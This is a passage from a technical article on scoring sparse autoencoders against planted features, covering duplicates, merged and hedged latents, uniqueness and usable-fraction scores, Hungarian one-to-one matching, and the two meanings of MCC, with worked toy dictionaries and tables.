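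This method of pruning suits surplus latents that rarely fire. It is less safe with copies that fire on different samples, particularly when some features are rare. Suppose e4 in dictionary B fires on only 2% of samples. The latents for e2 and e3 then fire on 10% each, the three copies of e1 on 3.3% each and the latent for e4 on 2%. Keeping the four most used latents would retain two copies of e1 and discard e4, turning a dictionary with every feature into the crowded one. Sulam and colleagues drew their planted directions with equal probability, so their experiment did not test this.

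The argument for ignoring copies holds when the question is whether a method can find the planted directions at all, as it was for Conjecture. It also holds for steering, since any copy of e1 gives the right direction to add to a model's activations. It does not hold for people who read or monitor single latents, unless they first group the copies and add up their coefficients. In B, the coefficients of the three copies add up to exactly the coefficient of e1.

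The argument also assumes that the dictionary is large enough. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for 16,384 planted features because, they argue, sparse autoencoders for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. If they are right, dictionaries in practice have no spare latents, and each duplicate leaves one more feature unrecovered.

### The uniqueness score

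Chanin and Garriga-Alonso include a direct measure of duplication in their benchmark. For each latent they find the planted feature with the highest absolute cosine, then count how many different features appear in the resulting list:

uniqueness = (number of distinct best-matched planted features) / (number of latents).

B's six latents have four distinct best matches, so its uniqueness is 4/6, or 0.67. The crowded dictionary scores higher, at 3/4, even though B contains every planted feature and the crowded dictionary lacks one. The score measures only how much of the dictionary is repetition, not how many planted features it contains.

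Uniqueness also cannot exceed N/L when there are more latents (L) than planted features (N). Conjecture's dictionary of 4,096 latents for 512 features could have scored at most 0.125, even though it recovered almost all of the features. Dead copies lower the score unless the researcher excludes them. A with two spares scores 1 if they are excluded, but otherwise scores 0.67, the same as B.

A more serious weakness is that uniqueness takes no account of how close the best match is. Every latent has a best match, even one that points in a random direction. If the planted features are spread evenly, a random latent is about equally likely to match any of the N. The probability that none of L random latents picks a given feature is (1 − 1/N)^L, or roughly e^(−L/N), so the expected score is

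uniqueness of random directions ≈ (N/L) · (1 − e^(−L/N)).

For 4,096 latents and 16,384 planted features, this is 4 × (1 − e^(−0.25)), or 0.88. With four times as many features as latents, random latents rarely match the same feature. With equal numbers of each, the value falls to 0.63.

Compare this random dictionary with one of the same size that contains exact copies of 3,072 planted features and spends its other 1,024 latents on duplicates of those:

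| Dictionary of 4,096 latents | Uniqueness | MMCS | Reverse MMCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 3,072 features found, 1,024 duplicates | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1 |

The dictionary that recovered nothing gets the higher uniqueness score. A uniqueness score is therefore informative only alongside a recovery score, and it should be reported with its own chance level. Similarly, for new kinds of autoencoder, Korznikov and colleagues recommend also training versions with frozen components and comparing them with the new one on each metric, rather than looking for a single pass or fail.

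### Counting dead latents and near-copies

Counting dead latents separates harmless unused latents from duplicates that fire, but the count depends on how long one waits for a latent to fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count latents that never fire in the evaluation data, while Choi and colleagues set the limit at a frequency of one in a million. The rarest features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark fire about once in 2,000 samples. A latent that tracked such a feature perfectly would have a 61% chance of looking dead in a test of 1,000 samples, but would fire about 500 times in the million samples they used to study dead latents. In those million samples, they found that some latents classed as dead during training still fired occasionally.

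Having no dead latents does not indicate good recovery. In the same benchmark, autoencoders that choose their latents one at a time by matching pursuit never had dead latents but recovered the planted features poorly. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, had many dead latents at low L0 but achieved the best recovery overall.

Choi and colleagues combine dead latents and near-copies in one figure, the usable fraction. They set aside the dead latents and group the rest so that every pair within a group has a cosine above a cutoff. All members of a group with two or more latents count as duplicated. They repeat this with cutoffs of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, average the four counts, and compute

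usable fraction = 1 − (dead latents + duplicated latents) / (all latents).

| Dictionary | Uniqueness | Dead | Duplicated | Usable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with two spares | 0.67 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.67 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Crowded | 0.75 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Every feature twice | 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Unlike uniqueness, the usable fraction distinguishes B from A with two spares. But it penalizes copies heavily because it counts all of them as unusable, including the one a researcher would want to keep. A dictionary with two working latents for every feature has a usable fraction of 0 and an MMCS of 1.

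Researchers can compute the usable fraction for a language model because it doesn't require planted features. In such models, near-copies can inflate other averages. When Choi and colleagues compared training runs on CLIP without the penalty on similar directions, matched latents had an average cosine of 0.85. Removing near-copies at a cutoff of 0.6 eliminated 41% of the latents and lowered the average to 0.78.

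But like uniqueness, the usable fraction can be perfect when recovery has failed. In their hardest test with equally frequent features, Choi and colleagues planted 12,288 feature directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 firing on each sample. Five of the existing methods they tried had no dead latents or near-copies, so their usable fraction was 1.00. When the researchers paired each latent with a different planted feature, the average cosine for these methods was 0.16 to 0.18, barely above the roughly 0.15 that random directions could reach. The researchers' own method also had a usable fraction of 1.00, but its average cosine was 0.98.

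## Merged features and partial credit

Dictionary C scores 0.707 because MMCS counts each of its two merged latents twice, once for each feature the latent combines. Trained autoencoders often learn merged latents like these, though usually in less even proportions.

### What an even blend scores

Take k perpendicular planted features and a latent that contains them in equal parts. The sum of the features has length √k, so the latent is (f1 + … + fk)/√k, and its cosine with each feature is

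cos(fᵢ, d) = 1/√k.

The blend's cosine with each feature, 1/√k, is 0.707 for two features, 0.577 for three and 0.5 for four. The blend contributes k × 1/√k = √k to the sum of best cosines, while a latent that matches one feature exactly contributes 1. No direction can contribute more than √k from these k features, because the sum of its cosines with them is its dot product with f1 + … + fk, which cannot exceed that vector's length, √k.

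A dictionary that merges features can therefore have a higher MMCS than one that isolates some of them. A dictionary with latents along e1, e2, e5 and e6 isolates two of the four planted features and scores 0.5, well below C, which isolates none. A single latent that blends all four features would also give a score of 0.5.

The effect matters most when there are fewer latents than planted features. If there are k perpendicular features for every latent, a dictionary of exact copies scores 1/k and a dictionary of equal blends scores 1/√k. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, blending four different features in each of the 4,096 latents would give an MMCS of about 0.50, compared with 0.35 for exact copies, even though the dictionary would contain none of the planted features.

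Averaging squared cosines would remove this advantage. The squared cosines between one latent and a set of perpendicular features add up to at most 1, so C and the dictionary with e1 and e2 would both score 0.5. But C would still get half credit for features it does not separate.

### Slight contamination

Most blends have one main feature and a smaller amount of another. If a latent points along f + b·g, where f and g are perpendicular planted features, then f + b·g has length √(1 + b²), so the latent's cosine is 1/√(1 + b²) with f and b/√(1 + b²) with g.

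| b | Cosine with the main feature | Cosine with the other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.981 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

For small b, the main cosine falls by only about b²/2, so MMCS barely changes. If we add 0.2 of e1 to each of the other three latents in dictionary A and then rescale them, MMCS drops from 1 to 0.985, which most readers would take for complete recovery. But steering a model by adding one unit of each of those three latents would also add 0.59 units of e1.

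We also can't tell from the main cosine what the contamination consists of. With m perpendicular contaminants of size b, the cosine is 1/√(1 + m·b²), so twenty contaminants of size 0.1 give 0.913. A single contaminant of size 0.45 gives almost the same value, and so does random noise of that length. We need the other entries in the latent's column of the table of cosines to distinguish these cases. One large second entry indicates a merged feature, while many small ones suggest noise or a diffuse mixture.

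### Double credit and partial credit

C and D have the same MMCS for different reasons. In C, the features e1 and e2 have to share one latent, which gets double credit. D has two latents, so each feature can have its own. We can pair e1 with (e1−e2)/√2 and e2 with (e1+e2)/√2. Both cosines are 0.707, and each latent gets partial credit because it is 45 degrees away from its feature.

D preserves more information about the features than C does. Its first two latents span the same plane as e1 and e2, although along the wrong axes, whereas C loses one of the plane's dimensions. Suppose a vector contains an amount a of e1 and an amount b of e2. Its projections onto D's first two latents are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, from which we can recover both amounts by adding and subtracting. C's first latent gives only (a + b)/√2, which is the same for one unit of e1 as for one unit of e2.

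D is therefore more useful than C to someone who can combine latents, though not to someone who reads them one at a time. One-to-one matching distinguishes the two dictionaries because it counts each latent at most once.

### Planted features that already overlap

When planted features overlap, a latent between them scores even higher. If f1 and f2 have cosine c, their sum has length √(2 + 2c), and the direction halfway between them has cosine

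(1 + c)/√(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c)/2)

with each. A latent exactly along f1 has cosine 1 with f1 and c with f2, which average (1 + c)/2. The halfway latent scores the square root of that. Since the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number itself, a dictionary with one latent for the two features always scores higher by merging them.

| Cosine between the planted features | One latent exactly on f1 (average) | One latent halfway between them |
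|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.707 |
| 0.15 | 0.575 | 0.758 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.866 |
| 0.8 | 0.900 | 0.949 |

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, a planted feature and its nearest neighbour typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.15, so overlap adds little to the score of a merged pair. It adds much more in low dimensions. With 16 planted features in 8 dimensions, as in *Position*, nearest neighbours typically have a cosine near 0.6, and a latent halfway between two such neighbours has a cosine of 0.89 with each. Anyone reporting MMCS in so few dimensions should also report how much the planted features overlap.

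### Narrow dictionaries

Training can blend features because blending reduces the reconstruction error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the smallest possible case, an autoencoder with one latent trained on data with two perpendicular features of magnitude 1 in 50 dimensions. They plotted the cosine similarity between each feature and the latent's encoder and decoder directions, which shows any mixture directly.

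When the two features fired independently, the latent learned f1 cleanly. The decoder bias, a constant added to every reconstruction, included 0.2 of f2, matching how often f2 fired, but a table of latents would not show this. When f2 fired only alongside f1, on a fifth of the samples where f1 fired, the latent's cosine with f2 was about a quarter of its cosine with f1 in both the encoder and the decoder.

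A short calculation shows why. Let f1 fire alone with probability p and together with f2 with probability q, and let the latent be (f1 + b·f2)/√(1 + b²). If the autoencoder reconstructs each sample by projecting it onto the latent, the average squared error is

p + 2q − [p + q(1 + b)²]/(1 + b²).

At b = 0 this equals q, because the latent misses f2 whenever it fires. The slope there is −2q, so adding a little of f2 reduces the error however rarely the two features fire together. The table shows the b that minimizes the error for the probabilities in the experiment and for two other settings whose loss the researchers plotted.

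| p | q | Best b | Error, clean latent | Error, best blend | MMCS, clean latent | MMCS, best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.300 | 0.046 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The calculation leaves out the decoder's constant and the encoder's threshold, but its best b for the experiment, 0.24, is close to the quarter found in the trained latent. In all three settings, the blend has lower error and higher MMCS than the clean latent. An experimenter who looked only at those two numbers would conclude that the blend was the better dictionary.

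A stronger sparsity penalty did not help when f2 fired only with f1, because a latent that contains some of f2 fires no more often than a clean one. It did help when f2 could also fire alone and was only somewhat more likely to fire with f1. In that case, the latent was mixed with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but clean with 0.1. When the features tended not to fire together, the latent contained a negative amount of f2, and a stronger penalty made no difference. With a second latent, the autoencoder recovered both features exactly for both kinds of correlation.

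Chanin and colleagues also looked for this kind of mixing, which they call hedging, in language models, where they had no planted features to compare with. They reasoned that if an old latent contains part of a missing feature, it should lose that part when the feature gets its own latent. They added 64 latents to each of several trained autoencoders and continued training both the original and the enlarged versions. Then they measured how far the old decoder directions had moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

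On Google's Gemma-2-2b, they found much more hedging in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even those with 65,536 had some. In one case, they added a latent that came to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets.

These results suggest that narrow autoencoders will hedge on the large benchmark too, since it has four planted features for every recommended latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and regard clean recovery by a narrow dictionary as the goal of the benchmark. When they strengthened the correlations between planted features, the autoencoders explained more variance but were slightly worse at detecting individual features.

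### Too few latents firing

An autoencoder with enough latents can still learn blends of features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* tested this with BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep only the largest coefficients across a batch of samples. This lets the experimenter set the average number of firing latents to any value, even a fraction. The synthetic data contained five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each fired on 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, f0, tended to fire with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated.

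With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five features perfectly. For an L0 of 1.8, the researchers started training from the correct solution to rule out poor initialization as the cause of any errors. Training still moved the latents for the other four features towards f0, though not towards one another. When f0 was instead negatively correlated with the other features, their latents gained a negative component of f0.

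The researchers could see the pattern because they plotted the cosine of every latent with every planted feature. They identified the cause from the repeated traces of f0, which MMCS would have discarded.

A larger test had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. The autoencoder learned the features exactly when its L0 was 11. At 18, some latents mixed features but many were correct, while at 5 mixing affected every latent. An autoencoder built with the correct directions and limited to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained one. When an autoencoder has to leave out some of the features in a sample, a latent that contains part of a correlated feature recovers some of what is missing.

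Autoencoders whose L0 started at 2 and gradually increased to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end of training, whereas those whose L0 decreased from 20 learned the correct features. This is a reason to check for mixing before using an autoencoder whose L0 was very low at any point in training.

The paper proposes checking the average absolute cosine between pairs of latents, which does not require planted features. If two latents for perpendicular features both contain a fraction b of the same third feature, their cosine is b²/(1 + b²), or 0.2 for b = 0.5. In the larger test, the average was lowest at the true L0.

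### When a blend is a fair answer

In some data the planted features rarely appear separately, so it is unclear whether a blend is a mistake. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) used two pairs of features, which we can think of as two shapes and two colours. Each sample combined one shape with one colour. A small network compressed the samples into two dimensions and stored the two shapes in opposite directions along one axis and the two colours along the other. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the compressed samples.

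The autoencoders mostly learned the diagonals, one for each combination of shape and colour, which the researchers saw by plotting the learned directions in the plane. They varied the learning rate and the sparsity penalty over two orders of magnitude but found no reliable fix. Each diagonal is 45 degrees from a shape direction and a colour direction, so a dictionary of four diagonals has an MMCS of 0.707. Four random directions in the plane have an expected MMCS of 0.72, so the diagonals score no better than chance.

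A reader of the post objected that this was actually a success. The same samples could have come from a different choice of directions, so the autoencoder had no way to learn which ones the experimenters had in mind. Another reader pointed out that diagonals incur a smaller L1 penalty. If a shape and a colour both have coefficient 1, representing them separately gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, but a single diagonal latent needs a coefficient of only √2.

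We can extend this calculation to the other versions of the experiment, assuming coefficients drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and stored directions of equal length:

| Samples | Average L1 cost, planted directions | Average L1 cost, diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Always a shape and a colour, equal coefficients | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Always a shape and a colour, independent coefficients | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| A single feature in 75% of samples, independent coefficients otherwise | 0.63 | 0.77 |

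The objection is convincing for the first two versions, where the diagonals do better on the autoencoder's training objective. It fails for the third, where most samples show a feature on its own and the planted directions do better on that objective. The autoencoders often learned diagonals even then. Demian Till, whose earlier post had prompted the experiment, commented that many of them had not found the best solution even by their own objective. The diagonals in the third version are therefore training failures and deserve a low score.

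Merging two planted features is most clearly justified when they always fire together in fixed proportion. If e1 and e2 always have equal coefficients, every sample contains some multiple of e1 + e2. Any two directions with that sum fit the data equally well, so no method could tell which two the experimenter chose. The most sensible answer is a single latent along (e1+e2)/√2, but MMCS gives it only 0.707 for each feature. With 100 perpendicular planted features, including five such pairs, a method that learned everything the data could reveal would score 0.97. It is fairer to replace each pair with one planted feature along the joint direction before scoring.

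Theorems about recovery exclude such pairs by assumption. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, require that all the groups of co-firing features that include a given feature have only that feature in common. If e2 is present whenever e1 is, every group that includes e1 also includes e2, and the condition fails. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, require every feature to fire without each of the others at some minimum rate.

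Two features that fire together can still be separable. If their coefficients are positive and vary independently, the samples fill the wedge between e1 and e2, and a method could in principle find the features at its edges.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the pressure to separate features with someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word, "sidewalktree", would save effort until the person had to describe a tree on its own and needed another word for "no sidewalk". But a small dictionary may combine features that usually occur together. Peng and colleagues give an example from an autoencoder with 2,048 latents, trained on the outputs of a Google embedding model. One latent, for text beginning with "ab", was approximately 0.85 of an "ab" direction plus 0.36 of a more general "a" direction. Both directions came from an autoencoder with 131,072 latents, so they are stand-ins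 for the model's true features.

The data can also leave a direction open when one feature fires only together with another, as "ab" does with "a". Let a parent feature have direction f and coefficient u, and let its child have direction g and coefficient v. Then for any λ ≥ 0,

u·f + v·g = (u + λv)·f + v·(g − λf).

The right-hand side describes the same sample with a different direction for the child, and both features fire on the same samples as before. If the features are perpendicular, the child's cosine is 0.894 at λ = 0.5 and 0.707 at λ = 1. A child feature can therefore have a low cosine because the data do not determine its direction. So for hierarchical data, Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary recovers which samples each feature fires on, rather than the feature's exact direction.

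### The case for partial credit

The best argument for a score that gives partial credit is that it can show progress before recovery is complete. For example, if training rotates each pair of latents in dictionary D towards the planted features, MMCS rises from 0.707 at 45 degrees to 0.866 at 30 degrees, 0.966 at 15 degrees and 1 at 0 degrees. A count of perfectly recovered features would stay at zero until the rotation is complete.

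In C, by contrast, suppose the two working latents move towards e1 and e3 before the unused ones align with e2 and e4. MMCS falls from 0.707 to 0.5 while the latents become cleaner, and rises to 1 only when the unused latents reach the remaining features. Partial credit is thus a good guide to progress when every feature already has its own latent, but it can fall as the latents improve when features share one.

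*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports an experiment with hundreds of training runs that shows both the use and the limits of a graded score. Plascencia planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and arranged some of them in parent–child pairs. The table gives averages over 20 runs at each of five L1 penalties, for autoencoders with 256 latents and half of the pairs linked.

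| L1 penalty | Median best cosine | Features with best cosine of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.472 | 2.2 |
| 0.0003 | 0.512 | 9.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.572 | 15.4 |
| 0.003 | 0.727 | 23.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.584 | 0.0 |

No run came close to recovering all the features, but the median best cosine still identified 0.003 as the most promising penalty. It was less reliable for comparing the other penalties. The median was slightly higher at 0.01 than at 0.001, even though no feature reached a cosine of 0.9 at 0.01 and about 15 did at 0.001.

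The middling cosines did not come from pairs of merged features either. Plascencia counted a latent as a merger if it lay within a distance of 0.05 of some combination of two planted features, with a weight of at least 0.1 on each and a cosine of at most 0.9 with both. This definition excludes slight contamination, but it would include C's working latents. There were no mergers in the 200 main runs or in 3,300 further runs with a more common training procedure. The autoencoders reconstructed the samples almost perfectly, but with codes 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones.

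When Plascencia doubled the length of training at the best penalty, the median best cosine rose only from 0.727 to 0.729, so the middling values didn't mean that the autoencoders were still approaching recovery either.

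## One-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm

MMCS lets planted features share a latent, which is how the two working latents in dictionary C earn credit for four features. One-to-one matching forbids sharing. It pairs planted features with latents, uses each of them at most once, and picks the pairs that give the largest total cosine. Mathematicians call this the assignment problem, and the textbook version assigns workers to jobs. Write T for the largest total:

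T = max over all one-to-one pairings of Σ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ).

With N planted features and L latents there are min(L, N) pairs, so the average cosine of a pair is

mean matched cosine = T / min(L, N).

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with absolute cosines. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adopted it for their benchmark.

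### Finding the best pairs

Twenty features and twenty latents already allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairings, so a computer cannot try them all. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, gets to the best one by adjusting the table of cosines. A case with two features and two latents shows the idea:

| | Cosines with latents 1 and 2 | Shortfall from the best in the row | After subtracting the smallest entry of each column |
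|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.85, 0.1 | 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.65 |

The algorithm first subtracts each cosine from the largest cosine in its row, so a zero marks the latent most similar to each feature. If the zeros were in different columns, the algorithm could match each feature to that latent and stop. Here both zeros are in the column for latent 1.

The algorithm then subtracts the smallest entry of each column from every entry in that column. Each complete pairing uses exactly one entry per column, so this lowers every pairing's total by the same amount and doesn't change which pairing is best. In the last column of the table, feature 1 has a zero with latent 2 and feature 2 has a zero with latent 1. No shortfall is negative, so no pairing can total less than zero, and these pairs are optimal. Their cosines are 0.8 and 0.85, which average 0.825.

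Larger tables usually need more rounds. If there is still no complete set of zeros, the algorithm covers all the zeros with as few rows and columns as possible and finds the smallest uncovered entry. It subtracts that entry from every uncovered row and adds it to every covered column, which creates a new zero without making any entry negative. If the table is not square, adding rows or columns of zeros is enough.

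The running time grows with the cube of the number of latents, so doubling the dictionary size makes matching take eight times as long. Song and colleagues report that matching two dictionaries of 65,536 latents took a few hours on a multi-core processor. By the same scaling, two dictionaries of 4,096 latents would take a few seconds. Running time is therefore a reason to avoid matching in the largest language-model experiments, but hardly in tests on artificial data.

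### Greedy pairing

A simpler method pairs the feature and latent with the largest cosine, removes both, and repeats. In the example, it pairs feature 1 with latent 1 at 0.9, which leaves feature 2 with latent 2 at 0.1, for an average of 0.5. MMCS is 0.875 because it uses latent 1 for both features.

| Rule | Pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| MMCS | Both features with latent 1 | 0.875 |
| Best one-to-one pairing | 1 with 2, 2 with 1 | 0.825 |
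| Greedy pairing | 1 with 1, 2 with 2 | 0.5 |

With absolute cosines, the total from greedy pairing is always at least half the total from the best pairing. This is because each greedy pair blocks at most two pairs of the best pairing, and neither of those has a larger cosine.

The example is also extreme, because its four cosines are possible only if the planted features themselves have a cosine between about 0.54 and 0.68. A latent with cosine 0.9 to one of two perpendicular features has at most 0.44 with the other, so it is less likely to be the best match for both. When recovery is nearly perfect and the features barely overlap, the two methods agree.

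In an early test, *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) planted 200 directions in 180 dimensions, with four firing per sample on average, and paired learned and planted directions greedily. Almost all the pairs had a cosine of 1, so a better pairing algorithm would have changed nothing. The paper also plotted the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the paired cosines, which are more informative than a mean.

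Greedy pairing is riskier when recovery is partial. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) uses the Hungarian algorithm for dictionaries of equal size and a greedy approximation otherwise. The approximation isn't necessary, because the exact method also works on non-square tables.

The Hungarian algorithm maximizes the total cosine similarity, so it may not match a feature to its closest latent. In the example, it assigns latent 2 to feature 1, although latent 1 is closer. Ties can cause a more serious problem. In the version of dictionary A with two spare copies of e1 that never fire, all three copies have cosine 1 with e1, so the algorithm may pair e1 with a dead one. The mean matched cosine is 1 either way, but anyone using the pairing to check when latents fire would find that the latent for e1 never does. Removing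 dead latents before matching prevents this.

### How it compares with MMCS

If there are at least as many latents as planted features, the algorithm matches every feature to a different latent. The cosine with that latent cannot exceed the largest cosine in the feature's row, so the mean matched cosine never exceeds MMCS, as long as both use signed cosines or both use absolute ones. The two are equal when each feature has its largest cosine with a different latent.

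The guarantee fails when there are fewer latents than features. For example, a dictionary containing only e1 and e2 has two perfect pairs, so its mean matched cosine is 1, but its MMCS is 0.5.

T/N never exceeds MMCS, because the total T contains at most one entry from each row. Likewise, T/L never exceeds the reverse MMCS, because T contains at most one entry from each column. The usual divisor, min(L, N), gives the larger of T/N and T/L. It is the number of planted features when the dictionary has more latents than planted features, and the number of latents when it has fewer.

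The next table adds two dictionaries from earlier sections to the five examples.

| Dictionary | MMCS | Reverse MMCS | Mean matched cosine | T divided by the larger count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (perfect) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (e1 three times) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| C (two merged latents, two unused) | 0.707 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| D (rotated pairs) | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| E (right directions, wrong firing) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
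| e1, e1, e2, e3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| e1, e2, e5, e6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The biggest change is in C. Only one of e1 and e2 can be matched to the first merged latent, and the other gets an unused latent with cosine 0, so the merged latent no longer counts twice. C now scores below the dictionary of e1, e2, e5 and e6, whereas MMCS ranked C higher.

Matching also removes the reward for hedging in narrow dictionaries. With one latent and two features, mixing 0.24 of the second feature into the latent raises MMCS from 0.50 to 0.60 but lowers the mean matched cosine from 1 to 0.97, which is a small change in the right direction.

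D keeps its partial credit. B still gets a perfect score because its two surplus copies of e1 are left unpaired and aren't counted in the divisor. Dividing by the larger count, six, would lower its score to 0.667. Whether that is fairer depends on whether surplus copies are a fault, and the same penalty would apply to the harmless spares in the other version of A. E scores 1 because matching, like MMCS, uses only directions.

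### What the divisor hides

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, a dictionary that exactly copied 4,096 of the 16,384 planted features would have a mean matched cosine of 1, even though three quarters of the features were missing. Chanin (2026) built this dictionary in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* as a perfect reference for checking other metrics. It contains the first 4,096 planted features, which are generally the ones that fire most often. A dictionary of the 4,096 rarest features would also have scored 1, because the matching does not depend on how often features fire.

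The score can fall even as a dictionary recovers more features. For example, a dictionary of 8,192 latents might contain exact copies of 6,144 features, with the remaining 2,048 latents pointing in random directions.

| Latents | Features found exactly | Mean matched cosine | T divided by planted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8,192 | 6,144 | 0.79 | 0.39 |

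The third dictionary has found half as many features again as the second and gets a lower score.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, measured the same effect in a version of the score that compares coefficients instead of directions. They took ten independent signals, kept some of them perfectly and dropped the rest. The matched score stayed at 1.0 however many they dropped, even when only one signal was left. The score of a regression predicting all ten signals from the kept ones fell roughly in proportion to the number dropped.

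The usual divisor is defensible. A dictionary of 4,096 latents cannot represent 16,384 features one by one, so it makes sense to ask how well it used the latents it had. If every dictionary in a comparison has the same size, using a different divisor multiplies all the scores by the same number and does not change the ranking. The usual divisor becomes a problem when sizes differ, or when a researcher first drops dead latents, which changes the effective size. Without its two dead latents, C has two pairs and its score doubles to 0.707. The dictionary of e1, e2, e5 and e6 would go from 0.5 to 1 if its unused latents were dead and removed. Removing dead latents is still sensible because of the problem with ties, but the divisor should then stay at the number of planted features, or the paper should state how many features have no partner.

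### Two meanings of MCC

Papers usually call the matched score MCC, for mean correlation coefficient. The name comes from independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals, such as several voices in one recording, where the score is an actual correlation. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) takes the absolute correlation, over all samples, between each true signal and each recovered signal, finds the best one-to-one pairing with the Munkres algorithm (another name for the Hungarian algorithm), and averages the correlations of the pairs. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) and Joshi and colleagues define MCC the same way.

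For a sparse autoencoder, that version would compare coefficients, so it is a score for codes. Song and colleagues kept the name and the matching but replaced the correlations with cosines between dictionary columns. O'Neill and colleagues used the same formula, with Pearson correlations, for both coefficients and dictionary vectors.

The Pearson correlation between two dictionary vectors is close to their cosine but not identical, because it first subtracts each vector's average entry. In the six-dimensional example, the perpendicular directions e1 and e2 have a cosine of 0 and a Pearson correlation of −0.2. Rotating the whole space changes the correlation but not the cosine, so the cosine is better for comparing directions. The difference hardly matters for random directions in hundreds of dimensions.

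It matters a lot whether MCC compares directions or coefficients, partly because chance levels depend mainly on the number of dimensions for directions and on the number of samples for coefficients. Joshi and colleagues found that pure noise scored 0.83 on coefficients when there were half as many recovered signals as samples. Readers therefore can't interpret "MCC = 0.8" without knowing which version was used.

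The two versions can also pair the same latent with different features. In E, matching by direction pairs the latent along e1 with e1, while matching by coefficients pairs it with e2, the feature it fires with. Both versions give E a perfect score, so detecting this mismatch requires a check that uses the same pairing for both directions and coefficients.

### Encoder and decoder partners

Matching on directions still leaves a choice between two tables, because each latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often this choice changes a latent's partner. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on encoder directions and once on decoder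 directions, then counted the latents that got the same partner both times.

| Training data | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 76% |
| 25 million | 80% | 83% |
| 50 million | 83% | 85% |

So between 15% and 33% of the latents had a different partner depending on whether they were matched by encoder or by decoder. With planted features, the decoder is the natural choice for the reasons given earlier, but in a paper that matches by encoder, the matched latents may be different.

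Agreement on a partner also doesn't make it a good match, because the algorithm assigns partners until one side runs out, however poor the remaining options are. For the BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 5 million vectors, the matched decoder cosines averaged only 0.454. Random dictionaries of this size in 2,304 dimensions would score below 0.1. But at a similar level of alignment to the BatchTopK average, Ghosh and colleagues show a pair from a ReLU autoencoder in which one latent responds to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with alignment above 0.8, both latents responded to comparatives such as those followed by "than".

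### Song and colleagues' experiments

Song and colleagues' paper, the conference version of *Position*, proposes measuring agreement between training runs by the mean matched cosine between two learned dictionaries. To show that this agreement is a usable proxy for recovery of the true dictionary, they also trained autoencoders on artificial data and computed both scores.

They had a theorem that gave them reason to expect good results from TopK autoencoders. It says that all runs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order, sign and length of its columns, if they meet three conditions: the autoencoder reconstructs its training data perfectly, the data contain a rich enough variety of sparse combinations, and the encoder recovers every sparse code from the sample that the decoder makes out of it. Nobody can verify the condition on the data for a language model, so the theorem is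 only a motivation in that setting.

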